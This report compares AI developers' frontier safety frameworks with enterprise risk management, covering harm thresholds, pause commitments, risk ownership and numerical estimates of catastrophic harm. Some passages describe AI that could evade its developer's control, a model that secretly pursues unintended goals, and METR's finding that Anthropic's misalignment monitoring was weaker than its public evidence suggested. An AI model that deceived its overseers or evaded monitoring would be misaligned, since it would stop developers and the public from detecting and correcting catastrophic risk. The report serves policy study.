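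The Berkeley group published a fuller profile for general-purpose AI in November 2023 and updated it in January 2025. It advises developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to use them when deciding whether to proceed with a model. These thresholds supply the limit that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, although the developer still chooses them, as it does in a frontier safety framework. NIST's July 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks. One is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a company following the supplement would be unlikely to overlook the pathogen.

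European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026, and Slovenia's edition is SIST's *Information technology* (2026). In the United States, NIST is revising its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST. Companies already disclose almost none of the harm their AI systems do to public information, and removing misinformation from the framework would give their risk teams one less reason to look for that harm. Catastrophic risk isn't on the list of removals, so the framework's advice to stop work when such a risk is present may survive.

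## AI companies' safety frameworks and their enterprise risk systems

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models to an acceptable level. It sets out which catastrophes to look for and when to hold a model back, both of which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

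Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers have begun to rely on them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give theirs to the EU's AI Office.

### How large a harm has to be

Three of the best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026. The table compares the harms they cover with those in three legal texts.

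| Document | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe harm," with no figure |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
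| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California since amendments in 2026; the 2025 bill set the figures at 100 people or $1 billion |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, with no figure |

None of these definitions mentions the developer's own losses. In that respect they resemble the safety standards for medical devices more than COSO's guidance.

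California's and OpenAI's thresholds are far apart, though. An AI incident as bad as the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and caused $16.5 billion of damage, would exceed California's but fall well short of OpenAI's. One as bad as the Bhopal disaster, which killed more than 5,000 people, would exceed both.

California's law also covers a catastrophe only if the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A flaw in a widely used model that made payment systems fail in many countries at once could cause billions of dollars in damage and still fall outside the definition.

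OpenAI deals with the difference by keeping two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy California and the EU, and uses thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It covers election interference and other harmful manipulation because the EU code does. The Preparedness Framework excludes persuasion on the grounds that it doesn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI handles persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance separate, and says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning.

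### What a threshold triggers

The companies decide when to act by testing what a model can do, without waiting for deaths or estimating how many there might be. The thresholds, such as those for biological and chemical weapons, each describe an ability that would make some catastrophe noticeably more likely, so the tests largely serve the same purpose as a likelihood band in a risk matrix.

| Developer | Ability that crosses the threshold | What the developer must then do |
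|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintain filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its current ones |
| OpenAI, High | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Secure the model, and build safeguards before releasing it |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of one without human help | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
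| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Secure the model, and write a safety case before wide release |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic has a further threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, which it says could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The tiers therefore separate some catastrophes by size, which a severity scale with a single top band can't do.

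A model's risk depends on more than its capabilities. A model that only ten trusted laboratories use is much less dangerous than the same model on the open internet, but both cross the same capability threshold. Google DeepMind accounts for this in a second step, where it considers how widely it will release the model, how well the safeguards work and how often people have attempted similar misuse.

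OpenAI has had to apply its strictest rule once. In August 2026 it paused some internal work on a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

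The threshold therefore burdened OpenAI with both the pause and new monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A risk register that listed only the company's expected losses might not have justified either measure.

But the written rule was to halt further development, and OpenAI paused only some of it. The company had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. By the time Constantin reported the rewrite, OpenAI already had evidence that Astra might have reached that level. When a company rewrites a limit that its product has reached, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is responding to better information or accommodating the product.

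Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, before it had to act on that commitment, Anthropic replaced it with two sets of measures, one that it plans to carry out whatever its competitors do and a stricter one that it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to the stricter set unilaterally, because the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

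Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In the more likely case of a close race with some careless competitors, it does not promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" doing so.

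### Who accepts the remaining risk

No safeguard is perfect, so somebody has to decide that what remains is acceptable.

| Developer | Who accepts the remaining risk | What the board does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | Usually learns of the decision afterward |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Its safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
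| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Corporate governance bodies review changes to the framework |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive can decide without it. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and controls its resources. Google DeepMind doesn't specify which executive or committee makes its decisions, so an outsider couldn't tell who was responsible for a bad one.

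All three companies let competitors' behavior affect how much risk they accept. They reason that if a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, one more model adds little danger. Suppose one such model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, and a second raises it to 1.1 in 1,000. The second developer can truthfully say that it added only 1 in 10,000. A third and a fourth can say the same, but the public faces the total risk, and no developer has a reason to be the first to reduce it.

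OpenAI allows itself to use this argument only if it announces any relaxation, stays more protective than the competitor, and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report if the comparison plays a major role in the decision. Google DeepMind lists other companies' models among the factors it considers but sets no similar conditions.

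Safety frameworks can also weigh the downsides of safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because stronger security would bring "costs to innovation." Slower innovation can harm the public, for instance by delaying a medicine. But the phrase also covers revenue the company would lose to a competitor, which harms the public much less.

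None of the three frameworks mentions an enterprise risk register or a company-wide risk appetite. OpenAI's legal document comes closer to ordinary corporate risk management. The company's legal department oversees updates, material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for EU purposes. Microsoft's 2025 framework goes further by putting its process under the company's general governance, including internal audit and board oversight.

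Signatories to the EU code are similarly asked to assign separate responsibility for owning the risk, monitoring it, overseeing it at board level and giving independent assurance, much as in the Three Lines Model. A developer could do this within its existing ERM system or build a parallel one.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

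| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where ERM has the most to offer. Companies could appoint a risk officer or give internal auditors access without a scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

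These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague policy might still be careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring takes subjective judgment and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also graded the companies against an ideal that SaferAI itself had proposed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since then, so their scores don't describe their current policies.

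Other assessments reach similar conclusions. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that frameworks vary in the risks they cover and that there is limited evidence on how well such measures work in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)," which is consistent with a top score of 34%.

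The law gives companies little financial reason to improve their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. It's also unclear what counts as violating a policy full of phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate." A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so the penalty could discourage the precision that would make a framework useful.

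### The case for using the ERM system

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should borrow established risk management methods instead of inventing their own. It says each risk should have a named owner, the board should oversee how senior managers handle it, and auditors who are free of peer pressure should challenge the decisions. Malcolm Murray, who worked on both SaferAI papers, also recommended ERM to developers in a 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers.

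Their method begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. The developer then works out how strong its safeguards must be for a model of a given ability. Suppose n people a year try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack. With the model's full help, each would succeed with probability s, and the safeguards stop a share k of them. To keep expected attacks within a tolerance of T a year, the developer needs:

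n × s × (1 − k) ≤ T

If attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the developer tolerates one successful attack in 10,000 years, the safeguards must stop 99.5% of attempts. If the next model raises the chance of success to 1 in 100, they must stop 99.95%. A developer whose best safeguards stop 99.8% could release the first model but not the second.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But the calculation shows the role of a tolerance, which current frameworks lack. They specify the ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and usually the kinds of safeguards, but without a tolerance nobody can check whether the safeguards are strong enough. Campos and colleagues add that most of this work doesn't require the finished model, so the developer can do it before training ends and avoid delaying a release.

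Putting the result in the ERM system would also connect it to the budget, because directors approve budgets partly from the enterprise register. If a safety policy never reaches the directors, its supporters have to rely on informal influence to get computing power and staff. The owner named in the register also has to explain each year why any safeguard is late.

Many decisions affect catastrophic risk without looking like safety decisions. Examples include cutting security staff, signing a large contract and opening an office where employees are harder to vet. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts for this reason. A company-wide system therefore also has a practical advantage, since it is more likely to catch such decisions than a team that reviews only new models.

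### The case for keeping catastrophic risk apart

ERM is also designed to compare different kinds of risk on a single list. Once a company measures mass deaths and lost revenue on the same scale, it can accept a higher risk of one in exchange for a lower risk of the other.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could hold back a model for three months while it improves the safeguards. The delay would cost the developer $2 billion in revenue and cut the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people over the following year from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The table shows what the developer would do under three ways of counting, the last of which includes a public limit of 1 in 5,000 on the chance of such an attack.

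| What the developer counts | Expected gain from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | $90 million | Release now |
| Deaths, at $10 million each | $900 million | Release now |
| Whether the risk is within the public limit | Brings the risk within the limit | Wait |

The developer releases the model when it counts only its own losses. It does so even when it values every life at the figure used in the California wildfire example, because its $2 billion of revenue exceeds the value assigned to an average of 90 deaths.

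That comparison is misleading even if we accept putting a price on a life. If the developer's customers would spend most of the $2 billion on a competitor's model during the delay, the public loses very little, yet the shared scale counts this transfer between companies as a loss to society. A proper cost-benefit analysis would count only what customers lose by waiting or using a worse product, which might be a small fraction of the revenue.

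A shared scale also hides differences in size, because every event bad enough to ruin the developer gets the top rating. A summary for the board would then show the attack in the same color as an ordinary bankruptcy risk, and perhaps with a lower likelihood.

Some people would also separate the two systems because risk managers answer to executives whose pay depends on growth. Moving catastrophic risk into a system those executives run could weaken a safety team that now has some independence. But executives can ignore a separate team's document if it has no place in the budget or the audit plan. BP's engineers never used the health and safety category in the Macondo register, and a second register would have been at least as easy to neglect.

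### A separate scale with a fixed limit

A mixed design would combine the strengths of both approaches. It would list the catastrophe in the enterprise register, so that the risk has an owner, a budget and an audit. It would measure harm to the public on a separate scale, with a limit that managers can't exceed to earn more revenue. An entry for the attack might look like this, again with invented figures.

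| Register field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Customer uses the model to make and release a pathogen |
| Harm to the public | 100,000 deaths |
| Likelihood | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Public limit | 1 in 5,000 per year for this many deaths, and lower for more |
| Loss to the company | $100 billion, shown for information |
| Permitted responses | Reduce the risk to the limit or withhold the model |
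| Owner | Senior executive with authority to delay a release |
| Outside check | Independent reviewers examine the estimate and the safeguards |

The harm field has no top band, so an attack that killed 10 million people would be recorded differently from one that killed 100,000. Insurance isn't a permitted response because it would pay for the harm without preventing any of it. Managers also can't accept a risk above the limit on the grounds that a delay is expensive.

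Once risk is below the limit, a developer could again consider costs when deciding whether to reduce it further. A rule like the UK safety regulator's, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, would keep the developer from stopping just because it had met the limit.

The difficulty is deciding who sets the limit. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk society is willing to accept, and ideally want regulators to set it through a democratic process. They cite the US aviation regulator, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator has set such a figure for AI, so for now they want developers to consult the public and publish their own figures.

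A limit that a company sets for itself is easier to remove than one set by a regulator. Anthropic made a promise to pause in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, and its board can change the current policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer pauses and loses its customers to less careful competitors, the total risk might rise. The same reasoning applies to any fixed limit. A regulator could apply the limit to every developer in its jurisdiction, though not to foreign ones. A company acting alone could at least require its board to approve any exception and publish the reasons, so that it can't routinely use competition as an excuse without disclosing it.

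A fixed limit can also do harm. If the model in the example would speed up vaccine development, a three-month delay could lead to deaths too. Under this design, people can still weigh those deaths, but those who profit from the release don't make the decision.

### Public-benefit duties

Risk management standards define risk by its effect on the organization's objectives, so public harm could count as a risk for a company whose objectives include a public benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people the company affects. Its charter purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* lists five goals under that purpose, and the first includes developing and deploying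 powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms."

Under ISO 31000 or COSO's framework, a mass-casualty attack would therefore belong in Anthropic's register even if it cost the company nothing. But the duty doesn't settle how much the attack should count, because directors have to balance the interests and the law sets no weights. They also don't have to choose explicitly between profit and the public, because a release can serve both. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes Claude helping teams respond to Ebola and finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could use them. Directors who believe in those benefits could sincerely conclude that the charter favors an earlier release.

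Anthropic's history shows how much discretion the duty leaves. The company had the same legal form when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise, and it defended both policies as good for the world. Under the Delaware law that governs these companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so someone injured by Anthropic's models couldn't.

Who makes the decision may matter more than how the purpose is worded. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), so they don't profit from a release. They are therefore better placed than the chief executive to uphold a limit on public harm, but in most cases the policy only requires the company to tell them after it has decided.

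OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release that the company's own thresholds would permit. On paper, this is the closest existing arrangement to a limit that managers can't trade away, but it sets no numerical threshold, so the committee has to judge each case. If the committee never stopped a release, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models were safe or the members were too timid to intervene.

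### Who checks the developer's estimate

Even a strict numerical limit would do little good if the developer could meet it by choosing an optimistic estimate of the likelihood of harm. Methods for estimating that likelihood are still disputed, so a company that wants to release a model has considerable freedom to choose a low estimate.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and says it will admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It must get an outside review if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important evidence. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they are allowed to publish their criticisms. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right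 conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that a model might secretly pursue goals its developers never intended. It argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without anyone noticing. If one were, however, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's ability to tell whether its models are misaligned.

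In October 2026 METR published a review of that part of the report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic and its reviewer, METR, both rated the risk as low, which an ordinary risk register would record as agreement. But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The low rating could therefore become wrong with the next, more capable model, and the people responsible for updating it might not notice.

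## Numerical estimates of catastrophic AI harm

A developer needs estimates of a mass-casualty attack's severity and likelihood to enter it in a risk register. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers have tried writing scenarios for insurers to price, estimating each step of an attack, and asking experts directly.

### Pricing events that haven't happened

Under a federal terrorism insurance program, US insurers receive a detailed scenario of a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta, and report what it would probably cost them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeatedly doing something similar for advanced AI.

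One group would write a scenario step by step, ideally including a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance for a living, would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The organizers would add the result to a running total, publish it and write the next scenario. If λₖ is the yearly frequency of event k and ξₖ is its average loss, the total is:

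Σ λₖ × ξₖ

Suppose the underwriters expect an AI-caused collapse of a power grid once in 200 years, at a cost of $100 billion, and an engineered pandemic once in 10,000 years, at a cost of $5 trillion. Each adds $500 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $1 billion. An analyst who counted only past events would estimate zero for both.

Separating the two groups helps because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Underwriters can take every detail of a scenario seriously and still give it a frequency close to zero. But they never find out whether they were right. Carpenter and colleagues derive the benefits of the procedure from a mathematical model, not a trial, and the model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. This assumption would fail if the underwriters all shared a mistaken belief, such as one about how hard it is to make a pathogen.

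The terrorism exercise also shares a limitation with a company's risk register. Insurers report their own losses from damaged property, interrupted business and the medical bills of insured workers, so the figures can leave out much of the harm to everyone else. An AI version would cover public harm only if the organizers asked for the whole loss, not just the insurers' share.

### Estimating each step of an attack

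Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break an attack into parts that experts can estimate separately. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. An attack usually has to get through several steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 33% of the time. An AI system that raised each step to 90% would raise the total to 59%. Small errors in the estimate for each step can likewise compound into a large error in the result.

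To connect these factors to AI, the researchers ask experts to estimate each factor as if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this only for the likelihood of creating working malware. In the full method, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

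*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven, the estimated yearly damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. But a panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind, ransomware against smaller businesses, and nine of the 43 specialists approached took part. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one person checked for implausible answers.

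In the ransomware case, the human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes ten or more times the simulated estimates. The two sets of estimates mostly agreed on probabilities but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is about 97% too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

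A developer also needs to know how much the danger depends on who can use the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the harm a model would add by a factor that depends on how it is released. Suppose a model would add $400 million of cybercrime a year if anyone could use it through the developer's servers. Limiting access to vetted customers might cut that to a tenth, or $40 million. Letting people download the model might triple the harm to $1.2 billion, because they could remove the safeguards. The multipliers in this example are invented, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own as illustrative.

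There is better evidence for the damage cybercrime already does, which is estimated at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased that damage by 10%, it would add $50 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $100 billion. Even the low figure is ten times the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe, although that threshold applies to property damage from a single incident rather than a year of crime.

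Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate the harm from biological weapons numerically. This is a serious gap because the major safety frameworks all cover these weapons. They don't estimate the harm from AI that automates AI research, and instead propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing.

A company can map the steps that lead to a catastrophe even when it can't put numbers on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, including biological weapons and a gradual loss of human control. Such a map can show where a safeguard would interrupt the sequence. However, Chin oddly classes the reach of chemical, biological and nuclear risks as "internalized," meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, even though a pathogen can kill strangers.

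### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 areas of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to things such as democracy.

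On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures, the average estimates stayed above 10% for five areas and above 5% for all 24. The table shows four of the areas.

| Risk area | No new measures (95% interval) | Practical measures |
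|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive race between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or once in 48 years. That is too frequent to count as "rare" on the sample likelihood scale in COSO's guidance.

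The intervals show uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, and that average could be wrong by much more than the intervals suggest. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each area, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Some areas overlap, so adding up the percentages would count some disasters more than once.

The definition of catastrophic is also very broad. Its financial threshold of $100 billion is only a fifth of what cybercrime may already cost in a year. One expert could have had a wave of fraud in mind and another a pandemic. Forecasting tournaments that asked about a far worse event, one that kills about 800 million people, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. The definition explains part of the difference between these estimates and the experts', but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes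 much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The surveyed experts also rated AI users and the general public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They typically rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable, because of lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage, but gave developers and governments the most responsibility for prevention. If the experts are right, a developer that judged these risks by its own exposure would tend to underrate them.

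### How much risk society might accept

An estimate is more useful when there is a limit to compare it with. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers state the most risk they will accept in each area as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths. Researchers mostly borrow the figures for these limits from other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the UK's nuclear limits, and Murray and colleagues cite the US rule for aircraft.

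| Source | Event | Unacceptable above | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK safety regulator | Accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | Industrial site |
| UK nuclear industry | Death | 1 in 10,000 a year | Plant |
| US aviation rule | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying | Aircraft |

Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, but they don't propose a limit for AI.

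The last column of the table matters for AI because the total risk depends on what each limit applies to. If 1,000 industrial sites each just met the UK limit, an accident that killed 50 people would happen somewhere about every five years. A limit for AI could apply to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If society accepted a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from AI and ten developers shared it equally, each would be allowed 1 in 100,000, and somebody would have to adjust the shares whenever a new developer appeared.

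MIT Sloan's summary of the survey describes catastrophic AI risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds." The survey can't establish that for deaths, since some of the catastrophes the experts had in mind may have been financial. The tournament estimates are easier to compare with the UK limit because they concern only deaths. If the limit fell in proportion to the number killed, it would allow an event with 800 million deaths about once in 80 billion years. The lowest tournament estimate, a 1 in 10,000 chance by 2030, is far above that. This isn't an official use of the limit, but even the lowest estimate would have to be more than 100,000 times too high for the risk to fall within it.

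*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests using risk limits mainly to decide which AI abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. A developer would trace how an ability could lead to mass deaths, estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and set its capability threshold there. Measuring the risks from cyberattacks and pathogens in the same units would also show whether the developer was being much stricter about one than the other. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the developer to decide afterward that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

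### When nobody knows the probability

A developer can sometimes make a sound decision without a precise probability. In the earlier liability example, a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would remove the risk of a $5 trillion accident. The safeguard is worth buying for society if the accident's yearly probability is above 1 in 5,000. For a developer that counts only its own $100 billion loss, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 1 in 100.

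If expert estimates of the probability ranged from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, the safeguard would still be worth buying for society at every value in that range, and the developer would still refuse it. Uncertainty about the probability therefore doesn't explain why the two decisions differ. Whether an assessment measures public harm or company losses, this uncertainty prevents it from settling the decision only if the plausible range includes both probabilities that justify buying the safeguard and probabilities that don't.

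Events nobody has imagined are harder, because they can't be entered in the register in any unit. Carpenter and colleagues can reduce the number of unimagined events by writing more scenarios, but they warn that a misaligned AI system might be more likely to do something its overseers hadn't thought of. A developer can still prepare in general ways, for instance by making sure it can withdraw a model quickly.

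### When the harm has no agreed unit

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that limits should cover large-scale harm to society as well as single catastrophic events. Some of that harm is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. It may also be missing from a company's losses. For example, if a government used an AI system to end free elections permanently, the developer might lose some customers but could still record a profit because the government would be paying for the system.

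A descriptive scale works better. Saeri and colleagues put "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" in their top level, alongside a million deaths, but concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths. The difference matters if a developer has to choose between preventing a dictatorship and preventing a pandemic. It matters much less if a regulator sets a separate limit on the probability of each, because neither limit requires weighing one harm against the other.

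Deaths measure only part of the harm of extinction, because there is no agreed value for the loss of future generations. A company's financial losses don't capture that harm either, because extinction would count the same as any other bankruptcy. People who refuse to put a value on the loss of future generations can still agree that a one in a million chance of extinction is better than one in a thousand. Each harm can therefore be assessed separately, even though the harms can't all be added into a single total.

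### When one event swamps the average

Expected harm is a poor guide when the likelihood of disasters falls more slowly than their size grows. In the next table, which uses invented figures, each event kills ten times as many people as the one before but is still a fifth as likely.

| Deaths | Probability per year | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
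| 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4 |
| 1 million | 1 in 125,000 | 8 |
| 10 million | 1 in 625,000 | 16 |
| 100 million | 1 in 3.1 million | 32 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 15.6 million | 64 |
| Total | | 127 |

Half the total comes from the last event, whose probability is the hardest to estimate. If that probability were ten times higher, the total would rise from 127 to 703. If harm has no upper limit and the chance of a harm larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), the average harm is infinite when α is 1 or less. In the table, α is about 0.7.

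Carpenter and colleagues assume that average losses are finite. They warn that assigning an infinite or enormous loss to one imagined event could make AI look unacceptable whatever its benefits. An infinite loss also makes the average useless for choosing safeguards, because cutting the event's probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion leaves the average infinite.

Setting a limit for each size of disaster avoids the problem because nobody has to add the rows together. Murray and colleagues similarly recommend modeling extreme losses separately, because their method probably underestimates them.

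Counting only the company's own losses makes the average much easier to calculate, but ignores most of the harm. If every event in the table would bankrupt the developer, each would count as the same $100 billion loss, and the rarer an event was, the less it would add to the average. The finance staff could have some confidence in the result even if they knew almost nothing about the last three rows.

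### Whether the numbers mislead

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies use the language of safety engineering for thresholds that are speculative or impossible to verify. Without a level of risk that society has accepted, such thresholds give only "a veneer of safety." A developer that reported a risk of 1 in 10 million a year would sound like the operator of a nuclear plant. Both would rely on expert judgment, but nuclear engineers also have decades of operating records. A numerical limit can make risk estimates less reliable because it rewards low ones, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges.

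The usual reply is that companies already act on numbers without stating them. Campos and colleagues point out that developers implicitly set a risk tolerance when they choose their safeguards, but most outsiders can't tell what it is. If a developer says it counts all public harm but refuses the $1 billion safeguard, it is acting as if the yearly probability of the $5 trillion accident were below 1 in 5,000. Outsiders could then ask for evidence that the probability is that low. This is a good argument for publishing the figure, but it doesn't make the figure more accurate. It also doesn't apply to every decision, since a developer that stops work because a rule requires it hasn't necessarily weighed a probability against a cost.

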